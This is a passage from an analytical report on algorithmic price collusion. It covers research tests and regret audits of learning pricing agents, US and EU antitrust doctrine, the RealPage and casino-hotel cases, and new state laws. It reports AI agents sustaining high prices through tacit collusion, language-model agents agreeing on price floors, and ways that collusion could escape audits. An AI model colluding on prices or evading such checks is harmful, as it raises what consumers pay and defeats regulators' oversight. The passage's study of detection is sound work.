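The first of their three tests extends the forced price cut used by Calvano and colleagues. After training, the researchers replaced one plant's agent with an optimiser that chose the most profitable offer each round, assuming the others would repeat their latest offers. The other three agents kept their learned strategies. If these three were colluding, they should lower their offers, reduce the optimiser's profit, and later return to their old behaviour.

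Rivals punished the deviator in both low-demand markets. Where costs differed greatly, all three rivals lowered their offers for a time and the deviator's profit fell. Where costs differed moderately, two rivals reacted strongly and the third hardly moved. The researchers suggest that the two could punish effectively without help, so the third had an incentive to leave the punishment to them. In the medium-demand market, rivals did not respond comparably, and the deviator kept its gains.

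The test measures whether the deviator suffers, but not whether its rivals gave up profit to punish it. Collusive punishment normally means giving up some profit now for higher prices later. But a plant that loses sales to a cheaper rival may lower its offer simply to win them back, which is competition.

### Taking away memory and foresight

If high prices depend on the threat of punishment, agents that cannot remember or plan ahead should charge less. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained new agents with very little memory of past rounds and almost no weight on future profit. Offers did not fall consistently. The size and direction of the change differed between agents and markets, and little changed in the medium-demand market. By contrast, the profits of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs dropped nearly to the competitive level when the programs had no memory.

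The researchers then repeated the forced deviation with the short-sighted agents. This time, the rivals' offers stayed largely unchanged in the two low-demand markets. The study counts this as evidence that the original agents colluded, because punishing a rival requires a record of what it did and an interest in later profit.

That reading is generous, because according to the study the test should have lowered prices and profits, and it did not reliably do so. Punishment did disappear, but this was almost automatic, since an agent with hardly any record of the past cannot respond to what a rival has just done. The experiment also removed memory and foresight together. It would have been more informative to test agents that kept their memory but cared only about current profit. If those agents had still lowered their offers after a rival did, the original response would probably have been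 ordinary competition.

The researchers attribute the persistent high offers to the line limits, which make them profitable even for short-sighted agents. A rule that stopped the agents from punishing each other might therefore have left consumers in these markets paying about the same.

### Letting competition run its course

In the last test, the plants start from their learned offers and abandon their learned strategies one at a time. Each plant in turn switches to its most profitable offer given the others' current offers, and the process repeats. This suggests collusion if the first plants to switch earn more initially but end up earning less than they did with their learned offers.

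In the low-demand market with medium cost differences, all four plants ended up earning less. With large cost differences, profits were generally lower. The medium-demand market did not have both the early gain and the later loss.

This process approximates the one-shot equilibrium, so it provides a comparison that the cost benchmark does not. In the low-demand markets, the agents had been earning more than they probably would have in one-shot competition. There is no such evidence for the medium-demand market, and no sign of punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its high prices to structural market power.

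However, the test can't distinguish collusion from failed learning. The agents may have passed up a short-run gain because they had learned that it wouldn't last, or because they never found it. The memoryless programs of Asker and colleagues would also have passed the test, since undercutting would have been profitable at first but left both sellers worse off once prices fell. In the electricity study, the only evidence against failed learning is the response to a forced deviation, which is ambiguous, as described above.

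### From the simulation to real power companies

Real bidding agents would have less information to learn from. In the study, the networks that scored each agent's choices during training could use joint information about the market, which rival companies would not share. The agents lost this access after training, but it may have helped them reach strategies that separate learners would have missed. A supplier that trains bidding software for several power companies could more easily reproduce these training conditions.

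Demand, costs and line limits stayed the same during each simulation, so any change in prices came from the agents. In a real market, an agent would have to distinguish a price drop caused by a rival's lower offer from one caused by increased wind power.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that restricting each agent to one number makes their finding stronger, since agents with more freedom could still use the same strategies. That is true, but freer agents might not find those strategies, and they would have more ways to undercut each other. The researchers tested only the three most suspicious markets and do not report repeating the training from different random starting points, so two passes out of three can't show how common collusion would be. They describe the results as an alarm bell, not as conclusive.

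### Auditing a seller's own records

All three tests require agents that an investigator can run, disturb or retrain. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a method that uses only data recorded while the software is in use. A competing seller should charge close to the most profitable price, given what buyers and rivals are doing. If the records show that the seller could have earned noticeably more by charging a different price, it was not competing in this sense.

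They measure the missed profit by swap regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by replacing every use of one price with another. Their example shows why they do not just compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuation of each product is a random number between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers charge 0.66. The exception is that the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30.

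This seller earns about 0.178 per buyer. No single price would have earned more than 0.177, so the seller has no regret by the weaker measure. But if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191. Swap regret therefore detects the high price, which the weaker measure misses because of the seller's special offer to poorer buyers.

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the program chose each possible price. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. If a program charges 0.60 in one round out of twenty, the auditor counts every sale at 0.60 twenty times and treats the other rounds as zero, which on average gives the correct total for a seller that always charged 0.60. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost, but doesn't need the source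 code or rivals' prices.

The original method works only if the program charges every possible price now and then. Hartline and his co-authors show that a firm can add a small share of random prices to any good program at little cost. But a shop may have reasons never to charge certain prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore lets the auditor assume the worst about untried prices. If the seller never charged 7, the auditor assumes that 7 would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought. A seller can reduce these sales estimates by trying more prices, so it bears the burden of showing that it competes.

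The guarantee requires a huge amount of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices between 0.1 and 1, the least likely is used 1 percent of the time, and the auditor wants 95 percent confidence at a regret threshold of 0.01. The formula in both papers then gives about 170 billion rounds, or more than 5,000 years at one price per second. With less than a quarter of that data, any seller would fail, however it had priced, because the test adds a margin for error to the estimate. The estimate itself can be useful with much less data, and the simulations in the 2025 paper use a million rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits online markets with very frequent sales, and leave a less demanding test as an open problem.

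### High prices that pass, and sellers that fail

A seller passes if, for some cost in the plausible range, its prices during the audited period were close to the most profitable response to the market. A seller with high prices can therefore pass. The power plant that the town cannot do without would pass, because its high price is its best response to the shortage. A pass also does not show that the software never colludes, since a program that decides at random whether to collude would pass if it happened to choose competition for that period.

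A colluding seller can pass an audit if the auditor does not know its cost. In the 2025 paper, two Q-learning programs pricing for sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, nearly 20 percent above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would have failed at a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its regret was only about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed it. Nobody had lied. The firm had given its program the correct cost, and the program had arrived at prices that suited a firm with higher costs. The paper suggests that suppliers could record the cost each customer enters, and that an investigator should otherwise establish which costs are reasonable in that market.

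A seller can also pass the audit while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The audit covers only the ways a seller could have rearranged the prices it used, and a seller that charges everyone the same high price does not reveal that it could tell its customers apart.

An auditor would also miss some of the effects of unequal repricing speed. The seller that repriced weekly in the earlier example charged 4.29. Against the same rival price, it could have earned less than half a percent more by charging 4.02, a difference an auditor would hardly notice. The seller whose rival automatically matched its price would be easier to detect, because it charged 6 and appears to have given up 12.5 percent.

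The audit also has to cover every seller. In the pairing that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, the learning program, which has no swap regret, would pass, but its rival, which picks prices at random, would fail. In the simplest version of their model, the rival earns 0.125 per period on average and could have earned almost 0.5 by always charging slightly less than the learning program. The second figure is calculated with the learning program's prices held fixed, so it leaves out the reaction that made undercutting unattractive.

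Hartline and colleagues deliberately designed their audit to flag programs that take rivals' reactions into account, because such programs can sustain high prices that no seller would choose as a simple best response. A human manager may lawfully decide against a discount because she expects competitors to match it, but the same decision by software could fail the audit. In a 1988 case that the paper cites, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions, yet the audit comes close to imposing that requirement on software.

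Sellers that merely optimise badly also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, since good pricing programs are readily available and no firm that wants profit has a reason to use a bad one. But it means an investigator cannot tell from a failed audit whether a seller coordinated or its algorithm failed to learn, and would need to know this, among other things, to decide who did something wrong. The audit is better at clearing sellers whose high prices come from scarcity or network limits.

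Agents built on language models would be awkward to audit in this way because they produce one price, usually without recording how likely the alternatives were. The 2025 paper suggests estimating those probabilities from how often the program charged each price over a short window, as long as its behaviour changes slowly. That helps little with an agent that settles on one price and keeps it, as the Gemini agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* did, because its records contain almost nothing about what other prices would have earned.

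### Screening, and access to the evidence

Competition authorities can begin by screening, which means searching market data for patterns that justify a closer look, such as margins that rise for no visible reason or prices that move together. Anyone can do this where prices are public, as they are at German petrol stations. The CMA reported in March 2026 that it was screening for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It uses the results as part of the wider evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

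That caution is justified. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou were in effect screening markets when they chose which ones to test, and they knew every plant's costs and offers. They still selected one market in which their later tests found no sign of collusion. An authority that sees only retail prices would find screening harder.

Public procurement offers better data because the buyer receives every bid. Hartline and colleagues report that Chassang, Kawai and co-authors applied a test for competitive bidding to real procurement auctions in 2022. This test requires the bidding history of all the firms, whereas the regret audit works with one seller's records.

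| Method | What the investigator needs | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Price screening | Prices, and ideally costs and sales | Anyone, if prices are public; otherwise the marketplace or the buyer who runs the auction |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its cost | The deployer or its supplier |
| Forced deviation | A runnable copy of the agent, with its rivals' agents or a realistic record of their prices | The deployer or supplier for one agent; a shared supplier for several |
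| Training without memory or foresight | The training software and a model of the market | Whoever trained the agent |

An outsider would need the firm's cooperation or legal powers for everything below the first row. The CMA says it has strong covert and overt powers of investigation and has built the expertise to examine algorithmic systems. A supplier that serves several competitors is in the best position to run their agents together and see whether they retaliate against a price cut, but it also has the most to lose if they do.

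Testing a runnable copy of an agent could miss collusion altogether if the test uses the wrong rivals, because an agent's behaviour depends on its opponents. For an agent built on a language model, the copy would have to include the same version of the model, the instructions, the notes and the price history. Hartline and colleagues add that testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a pricing program may face, and that a firm could hide those in which it colludes. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road. Reading the source code instead is expensive, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave.

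Unlike a Q-learning table, the records of a language-model agent may contain a written explanation of each price. Fish and colleagues' experiment with implanted sentences showed that worries about price wars can raise an agent's price, so a note that recommends avoiding a price war is relevant to why the agent did not undercut. It is not evidence that the rival agreed to anything or even shared the worry, because a seller facing fierce competition would also have reason to write the same note. To show an agreement, an investigator would need evidence of communication between the firms.

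## When the law finds an agreement in algorithmic pricing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All of these need at least two parties, so a firm that decides by itself to charge a high price does not violate it. US courts treat an agreement between competitors about prices as illegal in itself ("per se"), so the plaintiff does not have to prove harm. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their effects on competition. In both cases, the plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement.

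An agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken. Courts can infer one from circumstantial evidence, such as an exchange of sensitive information or a shared method of setting prices, as SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains. They do not infer one merely because prices move together. When firms knowingly follow each other's prices but each decides for itself, their conduct is called conscious parallelism, also known as tacit collusion, and is generally lawful.

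### Why firms may follow each other's prices

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and both charge €1.80. One raises its price to €1.90. The owner of the other expects that if she stays at €1.80, her competitor will return to €1.80 by evening, so she raises her price too. Drivers now pay the same price as if the two owners had met and agreed on it.

A court that wanted to stop a petrol station owner from pricing in parallel with her competitor would have trouble saying what she should do instead. It could order her to set her price without looking at her competitor's, but she also has to look if she wants to undercut it. It could order her to assume that her competitor won't react, but she would then be running her business on a belief she knows is false. Or it could set the price itself and change it whenever the cost of petrol changed, which is a price regulator's job.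 This is the classic reason for not prohibiting parallel pricing, and it lies behind the doubt that Judge Breyer expressed in 1988.

Courts also risk punishing firms that did not collude. If wholesale petrol becomes more expensive, both stations may raise their prices on the same day without either owner thinking about the other. Competition law relies on firms to pursue their own interest, so condemning the second owner for doing that is awkward.

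The argument is somewhat weaker for software. A judge cannot check what the owner of a petrol station was thinking, but a court could order a firm to remove rivals' prices from its program's data or set the program's discount factor to zero, and have somebody check that it did. Such an order might not lower prices, though. The programs of Hansen and colleagues reached high prices without any data on competitors, and removing that data would also prevent a program from deliberately undercutting them.

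### Concerted practices in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices". UK law uses the same two terms. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, traces the meaning of "concerted practices" to two early judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Imperial Chemical Industries* (1972), the court described them as coordination in which firms have not reached an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), it added that the firms don't need a worked-out plan, and that direct or indirect contact is enough if it aims to influence a competitor's conduct or to disclose what a firm intends to do.

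If one hotel manager tells another over lunch that she will raise her rates in June, and the other only listens, this could be a concerted practice in the EU even though they have hardly agreed on anything. EU courts presume that firms which remain active in the market act on what they have learned. In the United States, the conversation would be evidence from which a jury might infer an agreement.

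European law still requires some form of contact between competitors, such as a conversation over lunch. Under *Suiker Unie*, every firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, which protects a petrol station owner who simply responds to a rival's prices. Parallel prices can help to prove a concerted practice, but according to Brambilla, only if coordination is the sole plausible explanation for them.

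### Software that carries out a human agreement

The easy cases involve poster sellers on Amazon. The US Department of Justice charged David Topkins in 2015, and he pleaded guilty. In August 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that two online sellers, Trod and GB eye, had broken competition law by agreeing not to undercut each other's prices for posters and frames on Amazon's UK site. Ordinary repricing software would have undercut the other seller automatically, so they configured theirs to follow the agreement. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the arrangement.

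The offence in such cases is the agreement between people, which the software only carries out. Brambilla likewise concludes from European practice that using an algorithm to run a cartel does not change the cartel's legal character. The software may make the case easier to prove, because its settings record what the sellers wanted.

### What the users of a platform have to know

The Court of Justice decided *Eturas* in 2016. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies, and in 2009 it sent them a message through the system announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts for online bookings. It then changed the software to match, so no agency had to approach another. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

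The court held that if an agency knew of the message, a national court may presume that it took part in a concerted practice. The agency can rebut this by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities, or regularly gave larger discounts. The presumption of innocence prevents a judge from inferring that an agency knew of the message merely because it was sent. There has to be other evidence that the agency read it or must have known. The judgment is therefore more careful than Brambilla's summary, which says that courts may presume the agencies were aware of the restriction.

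Under *Eturas*, a firm that knows a platform is restricting competition among its users takes a legal risk by staying silent. The message in that case stated the restriction openly. A landlord or hotel that subscribes to pricing software usually receives only a price, and has to work out for itself whether its competitors receive related prices from the same source.

### The RealPage litigation

RealPage makes the rent software that Calder-Wang and Kim studied. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the later settlement to the court, describes two kinds of alleged agreement.

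The complaint against RealPage described two agreements. The first was to share data. Landlords gave RealPage access to their rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and its software used this confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. The second was to align pricing. Each landlord contracted only with RealPage, but competitors who used its software as designed came to set rents, price amenities and manage vacancies in the same way. According to the complaint, the landlords knew this and spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships. Built-in rules called guardrails could also override the software's model, in ways that tended to push rents up.

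The department added a claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation and doesn't require an agreement. It alleged that RealPage had shut out other software suppliers, because none could match its store of confidential data without signing similar contracts with landlords.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). These are its main terms:

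| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use only the landlord's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Location | Train existing models on areas no smaller than a state; train future models that use confidential data only on the whole country |
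| Rejecting a recommendation | Not prohibit or impede it; let each landlord set its own rules for automatic acceptance |
| Limits on rent changes | Apply the same limit to increases and decreases, with each landlord choosing its own |
| Surveys and meetings | Stop surveying landlords for confidential data, and stop discussing pricing strategies or trends based on such data with them |
| Supervision | Accept a monitor for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months |

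An exception for new buildings lets RealPage use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if the landlord has less than two years of data for the new building and none from a comparable one. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data from before 30 September 2024.

Most of these terms concern the flow of confidential data, and far fewer address the allegation that landlords adopted a common way of pricing. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The question is fair because competing landlords may still take recommendations from the same models. If such a model underestimates how many tenants leave after a rent increase, it will recommend rents that are too high to all of them, even if its data are a year old. Calder-Wang and Kim consider this kind of error a possible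 cause of the high rents.

The settlement also lets RealPage keep using publicly available rents. In most simulations where programs learned to charge high prices, past prices were all they knew about their rivals. So although the settlement removes the extra information that a shared supplier can provide, separate programs can still get the information they need for tacit collusion.

In October 2026 the same North Carolina court refused to dismiss several states' claims (Perlman, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*, 2026). A federal judge in New Jersey had let that state's case go ahead in May because the complaint alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, 2026). In the District of Columbia, a judge cancelled the jury trial planned for March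 2027 (Monterose, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, 2026).

Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). That equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that tenants nationwide pay because of coordination, according to Calder-Wang and Kim's uncertain estimate.

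RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department does not require the company to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A court that refuses to dismiss a case decides only that the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be illegal. Neither outcome establishes whether a landlord who used the software had agreed to fix rents.

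### The same hotel software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Guests of casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over a program that the company Cendyn licenses to the hotels, claiming that it raised room rates. The two cases reached different federal appeals courts, and the guests lost the Las Vegas appeal but won the Atlantic City one.

Lawyers picture a conspiracy through a common supplier as a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between the supplier and its customers.

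On appeal, the guests in the Las Vegas case dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired and argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, unreasonably restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Hotels that agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations would undoubtedly break the law, but these hotels had each bought a licence independently. According to *From The Strip To SCOTUS* (Brenner, 2026), the courts also stressed that the hotels could refuse any recommendation. The guests asked the US Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the decision.

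On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* that it was plausible that the Atlantic City hotels had agreed to fix prices. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* describes it as the first federal appeals decision to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing go ahead. A lower court had dismissed the case because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, nobody had alleged that it pooled their data, and each hotel kept the final say over its rates.

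| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together restrained trade | The hotels conspired through the supplier |
| Confidential data | Hotels supplied it, but the complaint did not adequately allege that the software used it for their competitors | The software allegedly used all the hotels' current data for its recommendations |
| Refusing a recommendation | Hotels were free to do so | Only by a special override, and the software scored each hotel on how often it used one |
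| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case may continue |

The decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The Ninth Circuit accepted in a footnote that its analysis might change if the software had shared the hotels' confidential information, as Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* points out. The Tennessee judge had let the renters' claims proceed partly because they alleged a "melting pot" of confidential data, according to Mondaq's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*.

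In the Atlantic City case, the alleged fall in occupancy suggests an agreement more strongly than the hotels' alleged acceptance of about 90 percent of the recommended rates. A hotel that ignored its competitors might accept as many recommendations if its forecasting tool were excellent. But between 2017 and 2019 the hotels allegedly filled 8 percent fewer rooms while their rates rose together, and a hotel with empty rooms normally has a reason to discount. Rising costs could explain some of this pattern.

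The 14 years are hard to reconcile with any theory of agreement, because the first hotel to buy the software had nobody to agree with. It can only have joined a conspiracy later, by keeping the software once others had adopted it and the hotel knew what that meant. This is close to the reasoning in *Eturas*, where an agency's failure to object after learning of the cap counted against it.

### Delegating a decision or buying a good tool

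Critics of shared software argue that competitors who take their prices from one source have handed over a decision that each should make alone. Mondaq's *What Happens In Vegas Stays In Vegas* offers firms a "Bob test", under which software probably shouldn't do anything that would harm competition if a man named Bob did it. Suppose Bob collects confidential booking figures from competing hotels each morning and tells each one what to charge. Few judges would think it mattered that the hotels never spoke to one another or sometimes ignored him.

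US enforcers have taken a similar view. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that competitors can break the law by adopting common starting prices even if their final prices differ. They also argued that a supplier can invite competitors to act together, and that competitors can accept by signing up, without agreeing directly with one another. The guests in the Las Vegas case add that default settings and built-in incentives influence prices even when a recommendation is optional. AAI warned that the Ninth Circuit's approach would exempt an increasingly common practice from antitrust scrutiny.

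The opposing view is that firms have always bought advice from people who also advise their competitors. A hotel may want the software because it forecasts demand better than the manager can, and the hotel next door may want it for the same reason. If those two purchases amounted to an agreement, a firm could break the law because its competitor bought the same software without its knowledge. There is evidence that such software helps firms respond to weak demand. In the 2009 recession, landlords who used pricing software charged less than comparable landlords who didn't.

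One way to separate the two is to ask whether the software would be worth buying if no competitor used it. In the invented market described at the beginning, a tool that always recommends the high price would cut a seller's profit from 20 to 5 if its rival kept its price low. A seller that buys the tool anyway presumably expects the rival to follow the same advice. A tool that only improves forecasts is worth buying whatever the rival does.

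This is a version of a familiar legal argument. Collusion requires firms to give up profit now in the hope of more later, so conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone is evidence of collusion. But real software can both forecast well and overprice, and its buyer may be unable to tell which it is doing. RealPage's customers could have gained from the forecasts in 2009 and from their competitors' high rents in 2015 without ever learning which they were paying for. A test based on what a purchaser expected would then clear the landlords, and attention would shift to the supplier.

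### New laws in California and New York

California and New York have both passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's AB 325 amends the state's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, and applies to every industry. New York's law, section 340-b of the General Business Law, covers only rental housing.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 15 December 2025 |
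| Software covered | Any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or influence a price or commercial term | Software that collects data such as rents from two or more landlords, analyses it, and recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms |
| Unlawful conduct | Using or distributing it as part of an agreement to restrain trade; coercing others to adopt its recommendations | For landlords, knowingly or recklessly setting rents or other lease terms on its recommendations; for suppliers and others, facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete |

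California's law defines pricing software very broadly, but its main prohibition still requires an agreement. According to SCOCAblog, the original bill would have prohibited competitors from using the same pricing algorithm, whatever data it relied on. Legislators removed this provision because they feared it would deter useful software. Only the ban on coercion applies without an agreement between competitors.

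SCOCAblog places two disputes outside the new law: the Las Vegas case and a California case about Yardi, a supplier of rent software. In the Yardi case, the court found no evidence that the software used one landlord's confidential data to advise another. SCOCAblog reasons that such programs do not use "competitor data". This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the law does not distinguish between public and confidential data, since Yardi's software did use public market information. The better reason for placing these disputes outside the law is that nobody had shown an agreement.

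AB 325 may matter most at the start of a lawsuit, because a plaintiff in California no longer has to allege facts that rule out independent conduct. Courts dismissed both casino cases at this stage, before the guests had any right to see how the software worked. A lower pleading standard could allow plaintiffs to examine many more programs.

New York's law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the software's recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, without requiring proof that landlords agreed with one another. Multifamily Dive describes it as the first state ban on using pricing algorithms to set residential rents. RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that the First Amendment protects recommendations as speech.

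On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the rule for landlords. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if there is a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that she found the fit too loose because the rule does not distinguish between public and confidential data. As written, it would stop a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had run public local rents through a program.

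The ruling is narrow because it leaves the rule against facilitating agreements in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue landlords under the other rule. Judge Caproni called it a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The attorney general asked her on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request two weeks later, according to Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026).

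New Jersey has passed a law on rental software that takes effect in July 2027. Lowenstein Sandler reports that it will prohibit landlords from paying for the services of a "coordinator" and will prohibit coordinators from facilitating either agreements or parallel pricing. Federal law does not prohibit parallel pricing without an agreement, so this law may face the same objections as New York's.

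Algorithmic pricing cases in the United States now usually distinguish between confidential and public data. The distinction appears in the RealPage settlement, the two casino decisions, the Yardi case and the New York injunction. It appeals to lawyers because a firm that gives private figures to its competitors' adviser has done something that can be proved. But tacit collusion needs only public prices, like those of the German petrol stations.

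### Agents with nothing in common

Suppose each of the two petrol stations now buys its own learning agent, from a different supplier. The agents see only the prices on the signs, and within a few months both charge €1.90. The evidence from the earlier cases is missing here, because the stations have no common supplier, do not pool their data, and have not received a message like the one in *Eturas*. SCOCAblog describes a hypothetical market of this kind and concludes that traditional antitrust law offers no clear way to address it.

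This would probably not change if both agents ran on the same company's language model. The stations would resemble the Las Vegas hotels, which had independently licensed the same product, as long as the model did not use one station's confidential data to advise the other. In California, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm because two firms use it and it uses competitor data, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

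European law makes it easier to attribute the agents' conduct to the firms. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how Article 101 applies to dealings between competitors, treat an algorithm as remaining under its firm's control, much like an employee or outside consultant. A firm that takes part in unlawful pricing cannot avoid liability by pointing out that an algorithm chose its prices.

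If the agents of two real firms agreed on price floors, as the agents in Anthropic's pricing game did, their messages would count as the firms' own under the principle in the Guidelines. The firms could hardly defend themselves by saying that no manager had read the messages. But the principle only determines whose conduct it is, not whether that conduct is lawful. If the agents merely watch each other's prices, the firm is responsible for conduct that would be lawful if an employee did it, so the Guidelines do not reach purely autonomous coordination.

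Brambilla accepts that such coordination currently falls outside Article 101, but argues that courts should bring it in by interpreting "concerted practice" in light of the treaty's purpose of protecting competition. On this reading, the agents would be in indirect contact because they make the market more transparent and reveal their strategies to each other through prices. They would also have reached something like a consensus, since each reacts to the other and recognises coordination as the best way to reach its goal. The hardest element to establish is that the firms *knowingly* cooperate. She would count the agent's own recognition of collusion as knowledge, but concedes that the requirement as courts have traditionally understood it would be very hard to meet.

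This reading would also make ordinary tacit collusion illegal, because if a visible price is indirect contact, then so is the sign at a petrol station with a human owner. Brambilla does not want that result. She distinguishes software because it is faster, more precise, and able to keep prices high in markets with more sellers. Those are good reasons for a legislature to treat software differently, but they don't explain why a price sign counts as contact only when software reads it.

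Her reading would also exclude many of the high prices that researchers have found. It covers the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, which had learned to retaliate, but not the memoryless programs of Asker and colleagues. Those programs had not learned that coordination was the best strategy, and priced high because their estimates of the profit from lower prices were wrong. A court applying Brambilla's test would have to find out which of these had happened inside the software, although drivers would have paid too much in either case.

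An owner's knowledge of how her agent sets prices does not amount to an agreement. Suppose the owner of one station reads her agent's notes every morning, sees that it avoids discounts because it expects the other station to match them, and leaves it running. She has still had no contact with her competitor, and she could lawfully have followed the same strategy by hand. To hold her liable, the law would have to replace the requirement of an agreement with another rule, such as a duty not to run software that she knows, or should know, keeps prices high in this way.

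## Who can be held responsible for an outcome nobody intended

A court can treat a pricing agent's decisions as those of the firm that runs it. But a human manager may lawfully engage in tacit collusion, so it is still hard to say what the firm did wrong.

In a hypothetical example, two online shops, Alder and Birch, sell similar coffee grinders. Each pays €70 per grinder, charges the competitive price of €100, and sells 1,000 a month. The shops then buy pricing agents from different suppliers, and both tell their agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents see each other's prices but never exchange messages, and within a few months both charge €120. Each shop now sells 900 grinders a month and earns €45,000 instead of €30,000. Its customers pay €18,000 a month more than they would have paid for the same grinders at the old price. We assume for now that costs and demand have not changed,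 so the 20 percent price increase comes from the agents.

There are six grounds on which somebody might have to pay.

| Ground | Who would pay | What a buyer or authority would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Alder and Birch | The agents did something that would be unlawful for an employee |
| Fault | Whichever shop was careless | The shop owed buyers a duty of care, neglected it, and would otherwise have charged less |
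| Objective standards for agents | The shop, or whoever designed the agent | The agent's conduct, or its design, fell below a reasonable standard, whatever anyone intended |
| A ban on certain pricing programs | A shop that runs a banned program | The program has the banned property |
| Strict liability | Alder and Birch | The agents raised the price, and by how much |
| Duties on suppliers and developers | The supplier or model developer | A safer design was feasible and would have kept prices lower |

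### What delegation changes

Human managers can also reach €120 without talking to each other. In experiments with three or more sellers, people rarely do this, but some language-model agents have. Tolerating tacit collusion costs buyers little if it is rare, but if software makes it common, a legislature has a reason to reconsider the rule.

Delegation also changes the evidence of intent. Alder's manager wrote one sentence that any shop owner might write. She never thought about Birch's prices, so she left no emails about following them. Her agent may have written pages of notes, but those are at most evidence of why the agent chose a price, not of what she wanted.

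Up to seven companies share the decision, although none of them chose €120. Each of the two shops has a supplier, each supplier may rent a model from a developer, and both shops may trade on a marketplace that displays their prices.

Harrington bases his proposal on the fact that an agent is easier to examine and correct than a manager. Courts tolerate tacit collusion between people partly because a manager's strategy exists only in her head. An investigator can in principle observe an agent's strategy by giving the agent different data and recording the prices it chooses.

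### Attributing the agent's prices to the shop

Alder can't simply blame its software. The EU's guidelines treat an algorithm much like an employee. Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes a defence, but a buyer still has to show that Alder did something unlawful.

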